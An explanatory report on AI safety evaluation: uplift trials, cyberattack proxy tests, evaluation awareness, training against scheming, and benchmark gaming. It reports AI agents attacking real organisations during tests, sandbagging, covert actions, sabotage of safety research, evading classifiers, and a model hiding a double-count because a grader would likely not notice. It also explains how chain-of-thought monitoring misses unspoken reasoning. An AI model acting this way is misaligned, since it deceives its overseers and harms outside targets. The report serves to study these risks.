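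No such trial appears to have published results yet. Rodriguez and colleagues still describe studies with more advanced models as future work. After learning the 2025 results, forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of participants given a model to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Their forecasts may be too low this time, since progress on benchmarks has been faster than most forecasters expected.

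### What a trial adds and what it costs

A trial, unlike a benchmark, includes the user, and it can also show the effect of time and experience. Over the eight weeks of the biology trial, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped. The trial also showed that 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although this might have helped them find out what was going wrong. A benchmark that records one answer to one question couldn't have shown either result.

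The comparison group matters just as much. In the biology trial, four novices with models completed the core tasks, but so did five in the internet group, which shows that novices could complete them without AI. If everyone had been given a model, the four successes might have looked like proof that AI had made novices dangerous. In the medical trial, the chatbot group had a success rate of about a third, and the control group did better with a search engine. Without that comparison, the chatbot group's rate might have seemed respectable for a free tool.

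Trials with these advantages take time and money. Luca Righetti of METR, one of the biology trial's senior authors, puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for making the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. The trial was therefore not unusually expensive, but anyone can run an existing benchmark on a new model, whereas a new trial needs new participants. The biology trial also took four people more than a year. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out while the trial was running.

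Benchmark makers are trying to bring their tests closer to real work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. This addresses one weakness of the older tests, but still doesn't involve a novice. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning for laboratory work, acknowledges that it doesn't directly measure whether models improve the results of experiments, and that scientists usually discuss a plan with a model over several messages instead of asking once.

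Trials can also understate what a model makes possible. Their results depend on the participants' skill in using the model as well as on its ability, and people may need months to learn to use a new model well. Other companies may also build tools that make it easier to use. In the biology trial, however, participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less, so more use alone would probably not have been enough to improve their results.

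Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers apply to every release. If a trial showed a larger benefit to novices than the benchmarks had suggested, developers could strengthen the safeguards on models already in use. He notes that this works only if developers can change a model's safeguards after release. A developer can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

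## Ruling out a dangerous ability: cyberattack tests

Evaluators use practice puzzles and simulated networks to test whether an AI model could carry out a cyberattack, because a successful attack on a real target, such as a power company's network, would cause harm. The biology trial similarly gave its participants harmless laboratory tasks instead of a dangerous virus. As long as models failed the cyberattack tests, developers could argue that the models were too weak to be dangerous, but in 2026 the leading models began to pass.

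### The inability argument

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965. An AI developer can argue in a safety case that safeguards stop its model from doing harm, or that the model behaves well even though it could do harm. The simplest option is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

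The detailed version for cyberattacks comes from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They begin with a specific danger, such as a technically skilled person with no security training using a model to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. They then replace this danger with proxy tasks that evaluators can run safely, such as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Evaluators set a pass mark, ideally by measuring how well people at each skill level do on the same challenges. If the model scores below the mark, the developer concludes that it can't make the non-expert as effective as an apprentice.

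That conclusion depends on four premises:

- The model failed the proxy task.
- The proxy task is easier than the real attack, so any model that could carry out the attack would pass.
- The testers drew out the model's full ability.
- The model did not hold back.

The proxy has to be easier for the model, whose strengths may differ from a person's. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers. Its failure was therefore little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does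 badly on.

How much of a model's ability a test reveals depends partly on how much computing the testers allow. For one set of tests, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under this limit, and all six every time without it. A developer that tested only under the limit might have concluded that the model couldn't reliably solve the sixth. Goemans and colleagues point out that some attackers, such as governments, may also have private training data that evaluators can't match, so they recommend setting the pass mark low enough to leave a margin.

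A model is sandbagging when it deliberately underperforms on a test. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of this. As a check, they suggested training the model further on examples of successful solutions, which should bring out hidden ability. Some newer models recognise tests and behave differently in them, which makes it harder to defend the claim that models are very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging.

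### What a pass proves

One premise of the inability argument is that the model failed the proxy task. If the model passes, the argument fails even if the other three premises are true. Passing doesn't prove that the model could carry out the real attack. Similarly, a person must be able to run a mile to run a marathon, but many people who can run a mile can't run a marathon.

The difficulty of the proxy affects how much a result proves. Suppose that before the test, evaluators think a model is equally likely to be able or unable to carry out a particular attack. Let a be the chance that a model passes the proxy if it can carry out the attack, and b the chance that it passes if it can't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model can carry out the attack is a/(a + b) after a pass and (1 − a)/((1 − a) + (1 − b)) after a failure. The table uses invented values of a and b for an easy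 and a hard proxy.

| | Easy proxy | Hard proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model with the ability passes (a) | 95% | 60% |
| Chance that a model without the ability passes (b) | 60% | 5% |
| Probability of real ability after a failure | 11% | 30% |
| Probability of real ability after a pass | 61% | 92% |

An easy proxy test is better than a hard one for ruling out the ability, but worse for establishing it. A developer that chose an easy test so it could argue convincingly that a model lacks the ability will therefore learn little when a model passes, and will need a harder test to find out how dangerous the model is.

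### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Capture-the-flag challenges mostly test one skill at a time, but an intruder in a real network has to combine many. To test whether a model can do this, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The steps include scouting the network, stealing login details and moving from one computer to another. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

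Long chains require high reliability at each step. If a model had a single try at each of 32 independent steps, it would need about a 96% chance of success at each one to complete the whole chain in 30% of its attempts. Models can retry a failed step, so the real requirement is lower, but a good score on separate puzzles still doesn't show that a model can complete the chain.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

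Three completions in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and six in ten with a rate between about 26% and 88%, so chance alone could explain the rise. The completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was stronger. The exact rate hardly matters for an inability argument, because a single completion shows that the model can do the task.

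The result depends on which version the evaluators tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at cyber tasks as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version. A developer that relied on the earlier scores would have understated what those partners could do with the model.

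AISI's simulation omits much of what protects a real company. It has no defensive software or security staff responding to attacks, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks that it had already entered, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. However, the test may not have shown the model's full ability, because Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

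### OpenAI's threshold decisions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's set of rules for matching safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and, as a precaution, made it the first model treated as having "High" cybersecurity ability. A higher level, "Critical", applies to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It also applies to a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

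On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. This meant only that OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked Critical-level abilities. The company still paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Pausing without proof that Astra had reached that level was sensible because a mistaken assurance could lead to a serious attack, while an unnecessary pause would delay some work.

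On 1 September, OpenAI went further and designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. This required a different kind of evidence, because it is a claim that the model has a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included the test items, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In separate expert-led assessments, it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

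These were real programs, so the results apply to the real world much more directly than results from a simulated network. But the first condition requires success against many critical systems without human help, and the published examples cover only a few programs. They are stronger evidence that Astra has a dangerous ability than that it meets every part of OpenAI's definition. The dangerous ability matters more when deciding whether to add safeguards.

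The designation did not prevent a release. OpenAI argued that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough, which is a claim about the deployed system. It restricted the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

### Intrusions during tests

While OpenAI was developing Astra, other AI agents attacked real organisations during tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation, none of them Astra, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, AISI detected unusual data leaving its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos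 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the attempts failed and, as far as it knew, did no real harm (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The Hugging Face intrusion proves, without any assumption about a proxy, that those agents could break into at least one real company's systems with the tools and access they had. It doesn't show how many other companies they could have broken into. AISI's incident provides no example of a successful attack, but it doesn't show that the agents were incapable of one, since nobody had tried to draw out their full ability against those targets.

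Both incidents are evidence of propensity, because the agents acted against outsiders nobody had asked them to attack. In AISI's case, this happened in about 8% of runs. That rate can't be used as an estimate for ordinary use because, according to Out-Law, AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards, deliberately provided internet access and not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. We would also need to know how many runs each model had before concluding from the totals of 17 and two that Mythos 5 is more prone to such behaviour than Sol.

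OpenAI based a propensity test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation, along with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI reports that Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and that Astra, the more capable attacker, never did. Astra may have become better at staying within its task, or it may have recognised that the opportunity was planted. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the intrusion and the evidence of Astra's ability as two separate reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

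The incidents also showed that trying to draw out a model's full ability makes accidents more likely, because evaluators have to give the model realistic tools and remove the safeguards that would hold it back. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), it announced that it could resume most of its testing after tightening its control of internet access and introducing live monitoring. A model without internet access is less likely to harm outsiders, but it also lacks a tool that real attackers have, so failing a test under these conditions is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

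### A better-defended simulation

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder simulated network, Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for an attacker. The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network used for research, with no instructions on how to do it.

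AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% in this simulation. The newer model's typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation.

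A pass on this test is stronger evidence of real ability than a pass on The Last Ones, because the network was better protected and the models had to find their own way through it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. But the evidence has gaps. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. The network was small and used no cloud services, which most real organisations rely on.

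A setup error created another gap by letting the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no login details. The December results therefore mainly concern what a model can do once it is inside the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI now plans to test models from both outside and inside.

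In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautions against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. He also thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. These two judgments are compatible because some companies are much better protected than others. Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks and worse protected than others, so anyone using it to argue that a model can't carry out an attack would have to specify the targets.

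### Tests without safeguards

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, so the results support a claim about the models but not about the systems that OpenAI offers to the public. This is the right way to test for an inability argument, because Goemans and colleagues define inability as being unable to do something even without safeguards. A model that fails without safeguards won't succeed because a filter is added, though it might with better tools. If a model succeeds, the result doesn't show whether the deployed system would have blocked the attack.

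To make a claim about the deployed system, a developer has to test its safeguards too. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, eight would give about an even chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts, so the risk could be much lower. Estimating it would require skilled, persistent attackers to try to defeat all the safeguards together.

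The model's own ability still matters whenever someone can use it without the safeguards. A thief might steal the model, or the developer's own staff might run it in a test, as happened in July. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, which is one published for download. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag behind the leading models by four to six months, and on that basis Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. A developer that can't make an inability argument for such a model can't rely on its own filters instead.

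Figures on actual attacks are only starting to appear. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The rise is consistent with the growing ability of models in AISI's tests, but organisations may also have become more willing to report attacks or quicker to suspect AI. The total also does not show which models the attackers used or whether the safeguards were in place. Researchers would need those details for each case to find out how well tests on a simulated network predict real attacks.

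## Models that recognise a test

If GPT-6 Astra ignored the planted opportunity in OpenAI's cyber evaluation because it recognised that it was being tested, its restraint is poor evidence of what it would do on a real company's network. Researchers call this kind of recognition "evaluation awareness".

### Two failure rates in one score

Let a be the share of cases that a model takes to be tests, r(aware) its failure rate in those cases and r(unaware) its failure rate in the others. Its overall failure rate is

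r = a × r(aware) + (1 − a) × r(unaware)

A model's overall failure rate can depend on how often it thinks it is being tested, which differs between a test and real use. For example, a model might fail 0.1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 2% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the test items as tests, its failure rate in the test is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use is 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2%, or about 1.9%. A developer who relied on the test result would expect 48,000 failures in 10 million conversations, but there would be about 190,000.

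Test recognition can also distort comparisons between models, which are often more reliable than claims about a single model. Suppose the next model has the same two failure rates but recognises 98% of the test items. Its measured failure rate would be about 0.14%, roughly 70% lower than the first model's, but users would notice no improvement.

The formula is a simplification, because a model can suspect, without being sure, that it is being tested, and because test items usually also differ from real requests in difficulty. It still shows that an evaluator needs to know how often the model recognises the test and how much that changes its behaviour.

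### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked. It may also mention unprompted that it might be in a test, usually in its chain of thought. And it may behave differently as a result. Only the change in behaviour distorts a score, but the other two are easier to measure.

Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 from real ChatGPT conversations, simulated ones (in which the model wrote new replies to real conversations) and six groups of conventional tests. A fresh copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. Other copies checked the chain of thought for explicit signs that the model thought someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, OpenAI's term for any reasoning about how people would grade or monitor the model.

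| Transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Spoken awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated ChatGPT traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of exploiting a grader | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of capability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The zeros for the capability tests are expected, because a mathematics problem is not a test of alignment. The scheming tests are more useful for comparison. GPT-5.2 could identify almost all of those transcripts as tests when asked, but it mentioned being tested in only about a quarter of them.

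Neither figure is a reliable value for *a* in the formula. The rate of spoken awareness is probably too low, since a model can notice a test without writing that down. The rate from direct questioning may be too high, because the copy of GPT-5.2 that answered saw the finished transcript and had no other task. Its reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. With the invented failure rates from above, the measured failure rate would be 1.5% if *a* were 26.8% and 0.1% if *a* were 99.99%, a fifteenfold difference for a model that behaves the same in use.

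OpenAI now makes a similar distinction in its system cards. The Astra card, as revised on 9 September 2026, separates metagaming from what OpenAI calls oversight gaming, in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean. Transcripts can suggest that a model has done this. A more direct method is to change only the model's awareness of being tested and measure its behaviour again.

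### Training models not to scheme

A scheming model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, used covert actions as a proxy for scheming. They defined a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

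The researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these independently of the training environments, so a model couldn't do well just by repeating what it had practised. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, about a 30-fold reduction in each.

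However, the training also made the models more aware of being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the models' chains of thought, and rarer when they inserted it. Awareness therefore caused some of the good behaviour, so part of the thirtyfold reduction may not carry over to real use.

Suppose the training changed only how often o3 recognised a test. Before training, its overall rate of covert actions was 13%, so its rate when unaware must have been at least that high. By the mixture formula, o3 would then have had to recognise at least about 97% of the tests for the overall rate to fall to 0.4%. GPT-5.2, a later model, could identify nearly all of its scheming tests when asked, so 97% is possible, but that is a high rate to require. It's more plausible that the training did reduce covert actions in situations that the models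 took to be real, but by a factor much smaller than 30.

A result from OpenAI's Chat Deception test, which uses conversations representative of real ones, also supports this reading. The training reduced deception there from 31.4% to 14.2%, a much smaller reduction than in the scheming tests. OpenAI warns that the two results aren't directly comparable because the methods differ, and it doesn't fully understand why the reductions were so different. One possible reason is that models were more aware of being evaluated in the scheming tests.

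A developer can't avoid the problem by leaving out the training against scheming. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces o3's awareness to an earlier stage, when the company trained it only to be more capable. Over part of that stage, spoken awareness on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the growth in metagaming, which also occurred in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

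### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Editing a chain of thought can only affect awareness that the model puts into words. Anthropic has tried to affect unstated awareness by changing the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that represents the idea of being tested, weaken it while the model works, and run the same tests again. They try to lower *a* in the formula without changing the test items.

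Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 while suppressing its recognition that it was being tested. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic concluded that the model may be more likely to help with misuse in realistic conditions than its tests suggested.

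Anthropic also offered a more reassuring explanation. Wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so it would also do this when a real user asks for something harmful. Mowshowitz remarks that this shouldn't be hard to check. One way would be to apply the same suppression to real conversations where people attempted misuse. If the model refused less often there too, the suppressed pattern would be helping it refuse real misuse, and the original scores would be less misleading than they seem.

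The small effect is also hard to interpret. According to Mowshowitz, suppression reduced the test awareness that Opus 4.6 expressed in its output but had little effect on awareness it didn't express. If the model in the invented example went from recognising 80% of the tests to recognising 60%, its measured failure rate would rise from 0.48% to 0.86%, still less than half of the 1.9% in use. The experiment can also overstate the effect, because interfering with a network's activations may worsen the model's behaviour in general. Weakening unrelated patterns by the same amount would show how much of the change comes from the interference itself.

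The effect may vary a lot between models. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppressing the model's recognition of tests reportedly raised deceptive behaviour more sharply than in any earlier Claude model. Anthropic described the result as moderately concerning and then released the model. A small effect in one model therefore doesn't justify skipping the experiment on the next.

### When awareness makes a model look worse

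A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test, the opposite of what the examples so far have assumed. It may realise that it's in an alignment test and wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. Or it may treat an implausible scenario as a game with no real victims. In such cases r(aware) is higher than r(unaware), and the test overstates the danger. If the two rates in the invented example were swapped, the test would show a rate of 1.62%, while the rate in real use would be about 0.2%.

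OpenAI's study of o3 provides some evidence that models recognise tests. In one test, Sandbagging QA, researchers tell the model that it's in an evaluation and that a high score will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, metagaming (reasoning about the evaluation) in this test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. When researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score would block deployment, metagaming did not show the same increase during capability training. Awareness in this test seems to depend on the consequences of a high score.

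These figures don't prove that awareness caused the bad behaviour. OpenAI changed o3 in many ways between the two versions, and the same training had different effects in other tests. In Log Falsification, where the model can falsify records to avoid a penalty, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether o3 had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the test. The experiments in which researchers edited the chain of thought are stronger causal evidence. In those experiments, more awareness led to fewer covert actions overall, though it may still increase misbehaviour in particular tests.

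An evaluator who finds high awareness therefore can't just adjust the failure rate upwards. Apollo took this view when it tested Astra, concluding that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" of either alignment or misalignment, as quoted in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites evaluation awareness as a reason to doubt the result with the planted opportunity. Such doubts are justified, but they weaken the evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol without providing evidence that Astra misbehaves in real use.

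### More realistic tests

One remedy is to write tests that a model can't distinguish from real use. Simulated ChatGPT traffic comes close, since GPT-5.2 classed about 5% of conversations as tests in both the real and the simulated traffic. This is a good reason to prefer simulation when testing for common kinds of misbehaviour. But ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to sabotage a research project or disable its own monitoring, so evaluators have to construct those situations, which are easier to recognise as tests.

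For Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), AISI tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research agent inside a company. In an environment made realistic with new methods, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs. In a second test, AISI gave the model a transcript in which the sabotage had already begun. Opus 5 mentioned a possible test in 2.8% of those runs. It actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 runs, compared with 13.6% for Claude Mythos 5.

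Yet Opus 5 was better at spotting the imitation than any earlier Claude model in the comparison. AISI showed it pairs consisting of real deployment data and a synthetic reproduction, and it told them apart 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. A model in a test has only one transcript to judge, which is harder than choosing between two. Under the usual statistical model of such choices, 95% accuracy with pairs still corresponds to about 88% with single transcripts.

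Making tests more realistic may therefore have reduced the model's mentions of being tested more than its ability to recognise a test. AISI concludes that it can't be confident that good performance in its tests represents behaviour in deployment. Two cases in 1,482 is a low rate even allowing for chance (the true rate in this test is unlikely to exceed 0.5%), but it may mainly measure r(aware).

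Discarding every transcript in which the model mentions a test doesn't remove those in which it recognises the test without saying so. The remaining transcripts may also come from scenarios with fewer opportunities to misbehave, in which case their failure rate could be less accurate than the rate for the full set.

Training a model to stop mentioning tests would be even worse. The model might continue to recognise them without saying so, and evaluators would lose their easiest way of noticing the problem.

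### Readings of unspoken awareness

Anthropic's 2026 system cards show why evaluators can't rely on models to say when they recognise a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, Opus 5 did so less than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, and the company doesn't know why. The decline is weak evidence that Opus 5 is worse at recognising tests, because it could identify AISI's tests well when asked. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic describes the model's awareness of being tested and its reasoning about grading as significant and "not always verbalized". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that the Opus 4.8 card underestimates the model's awareness of being tested, and points out that monitoring the chain of thought misses any reasoning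 that isn't written there.

To look for signs that Opus 5 recognised a test without saying so, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's activations into short English descriptions. In one task, Opus 5 had to audit expenses, and the prompt didn't mention grading. The model noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both and note the overlap. At that point the tool produced descriptions such as "the grader likely won't care". The final answer gave the double-counted total and didn't mention the overlap.

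Here the model appears to act on an awareness that its written reasoning doesn't reveal. The example doesn't show how often this happens, because Anthropic mostly chose transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning and took the activations from an earlier version of the model. The descriptions also come from another trained network, which may make mistakes. A stronger check would combine the two internal methods by weakening the pattern that the tool describes as thinking about a grader and seeing whether the note about the overlap returns.

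Such methods are becoming more important because written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol can. When researchers instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations without being caught, it succeeded. This does not show that Astra does so without instruction, but an absence of suspicious reasoning is now weaker evidence than it was with earlier models.

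### Checks after release

A developer that measures misbehaviour in real use does not need to estimate how often the model mistakes real conversations for tests, because the measured rate already reflects those mistakes. This is the best check on a test score for behaviour that is fairly common and does limited harm. However, it comes too late to prevent the first failures, which is a serious drawback if a single failure could be catastrophic. A limited release inside the company reduces that risk but does not eliminate it.

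When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found that the model tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of responses. The rate for Mythos 5 was comparable, although the two models' results differed by a factor of about 100 in AISI's test of continuing sabotage. The two measurements cover different behaviour, so they don't contradict each other. But a buyer who saw only AISI's figures might expect a difference in everyday use that Anthropic didn't find in its monitoring.

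A deployed model might also behave well only when it believes someone is watching. OpenAI gives the example of a model that expects less monitoring because it thinks a customer's sensitive data makes logging less likely. In samples of real traffic, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of its employees' coding conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies, and none of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in deployment. Stated reasoning about oversight this rare can hardly affect an average taken over all traffic. It could still matter in the few conversations where the model has an opportunity to do serious harm and a reason to think nobody will check.

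## Gaming: scores that rise without the property they stand for

A model that recognises a test can earn a better score than its behaviour in use warrants. Scores can also mislead because people want them to be high. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the familiar short version of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

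Suppose that models which refuse more of the requests in a test also do less harm in use, and that no developer has seen the test. A high score is then a useful sign of safety. Once developers train their models to pass, some will pass because they have learned those particular requests, and the score will become a worse guide to the harm they do. Training to pass a test tends to have this effect, but it would be welcome if the only way to raise the score were to make the model safer.

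Gaming means raising a score without improving the property it stands for. Eriksson and colleagues list it among the systemic flaws of AI benchmarks, along with misaligned incentives. It can happen when a developer picks whichever of several versions of a model happened to score highest, when a model has already seen the test, or when a model exploits a flaw in the scoring. The best-documented cases come from capability tests, but all three can affect safety tests too.

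### Picking the best of 27 versions

LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard on which visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

where π is a model's strength. The published score is a rescaled logarithm of π. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.

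In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. The launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which ranked second. Anyone who chose Maverick for that ranking got a different model, the standard version, which later ranked 32nd according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Many models have nearly equal scores, so the drop in rank makes the difference in votes look larger than it was. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. The experimental version's replies were longer, with more formatting and many emoticons, and it fell from second to fifth when the Arena adjusted for style.

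Meta had also tested many versions in private. Singh and colleagues identified 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard in the three-month run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard over the same period. A developer can look at the private scores, release the version that did best and publish only that result.

Selecting the highest-scoring of several versions of a model raises the expected score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the true level plus a random error, and the highest score probably had a lucky error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions scores on average 2.0 standard deviations above its true level.

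| Versions tested | Expected luck of the best, in standard deviations | In Arena points, if the standard deviation is 11 | In Arena points, if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

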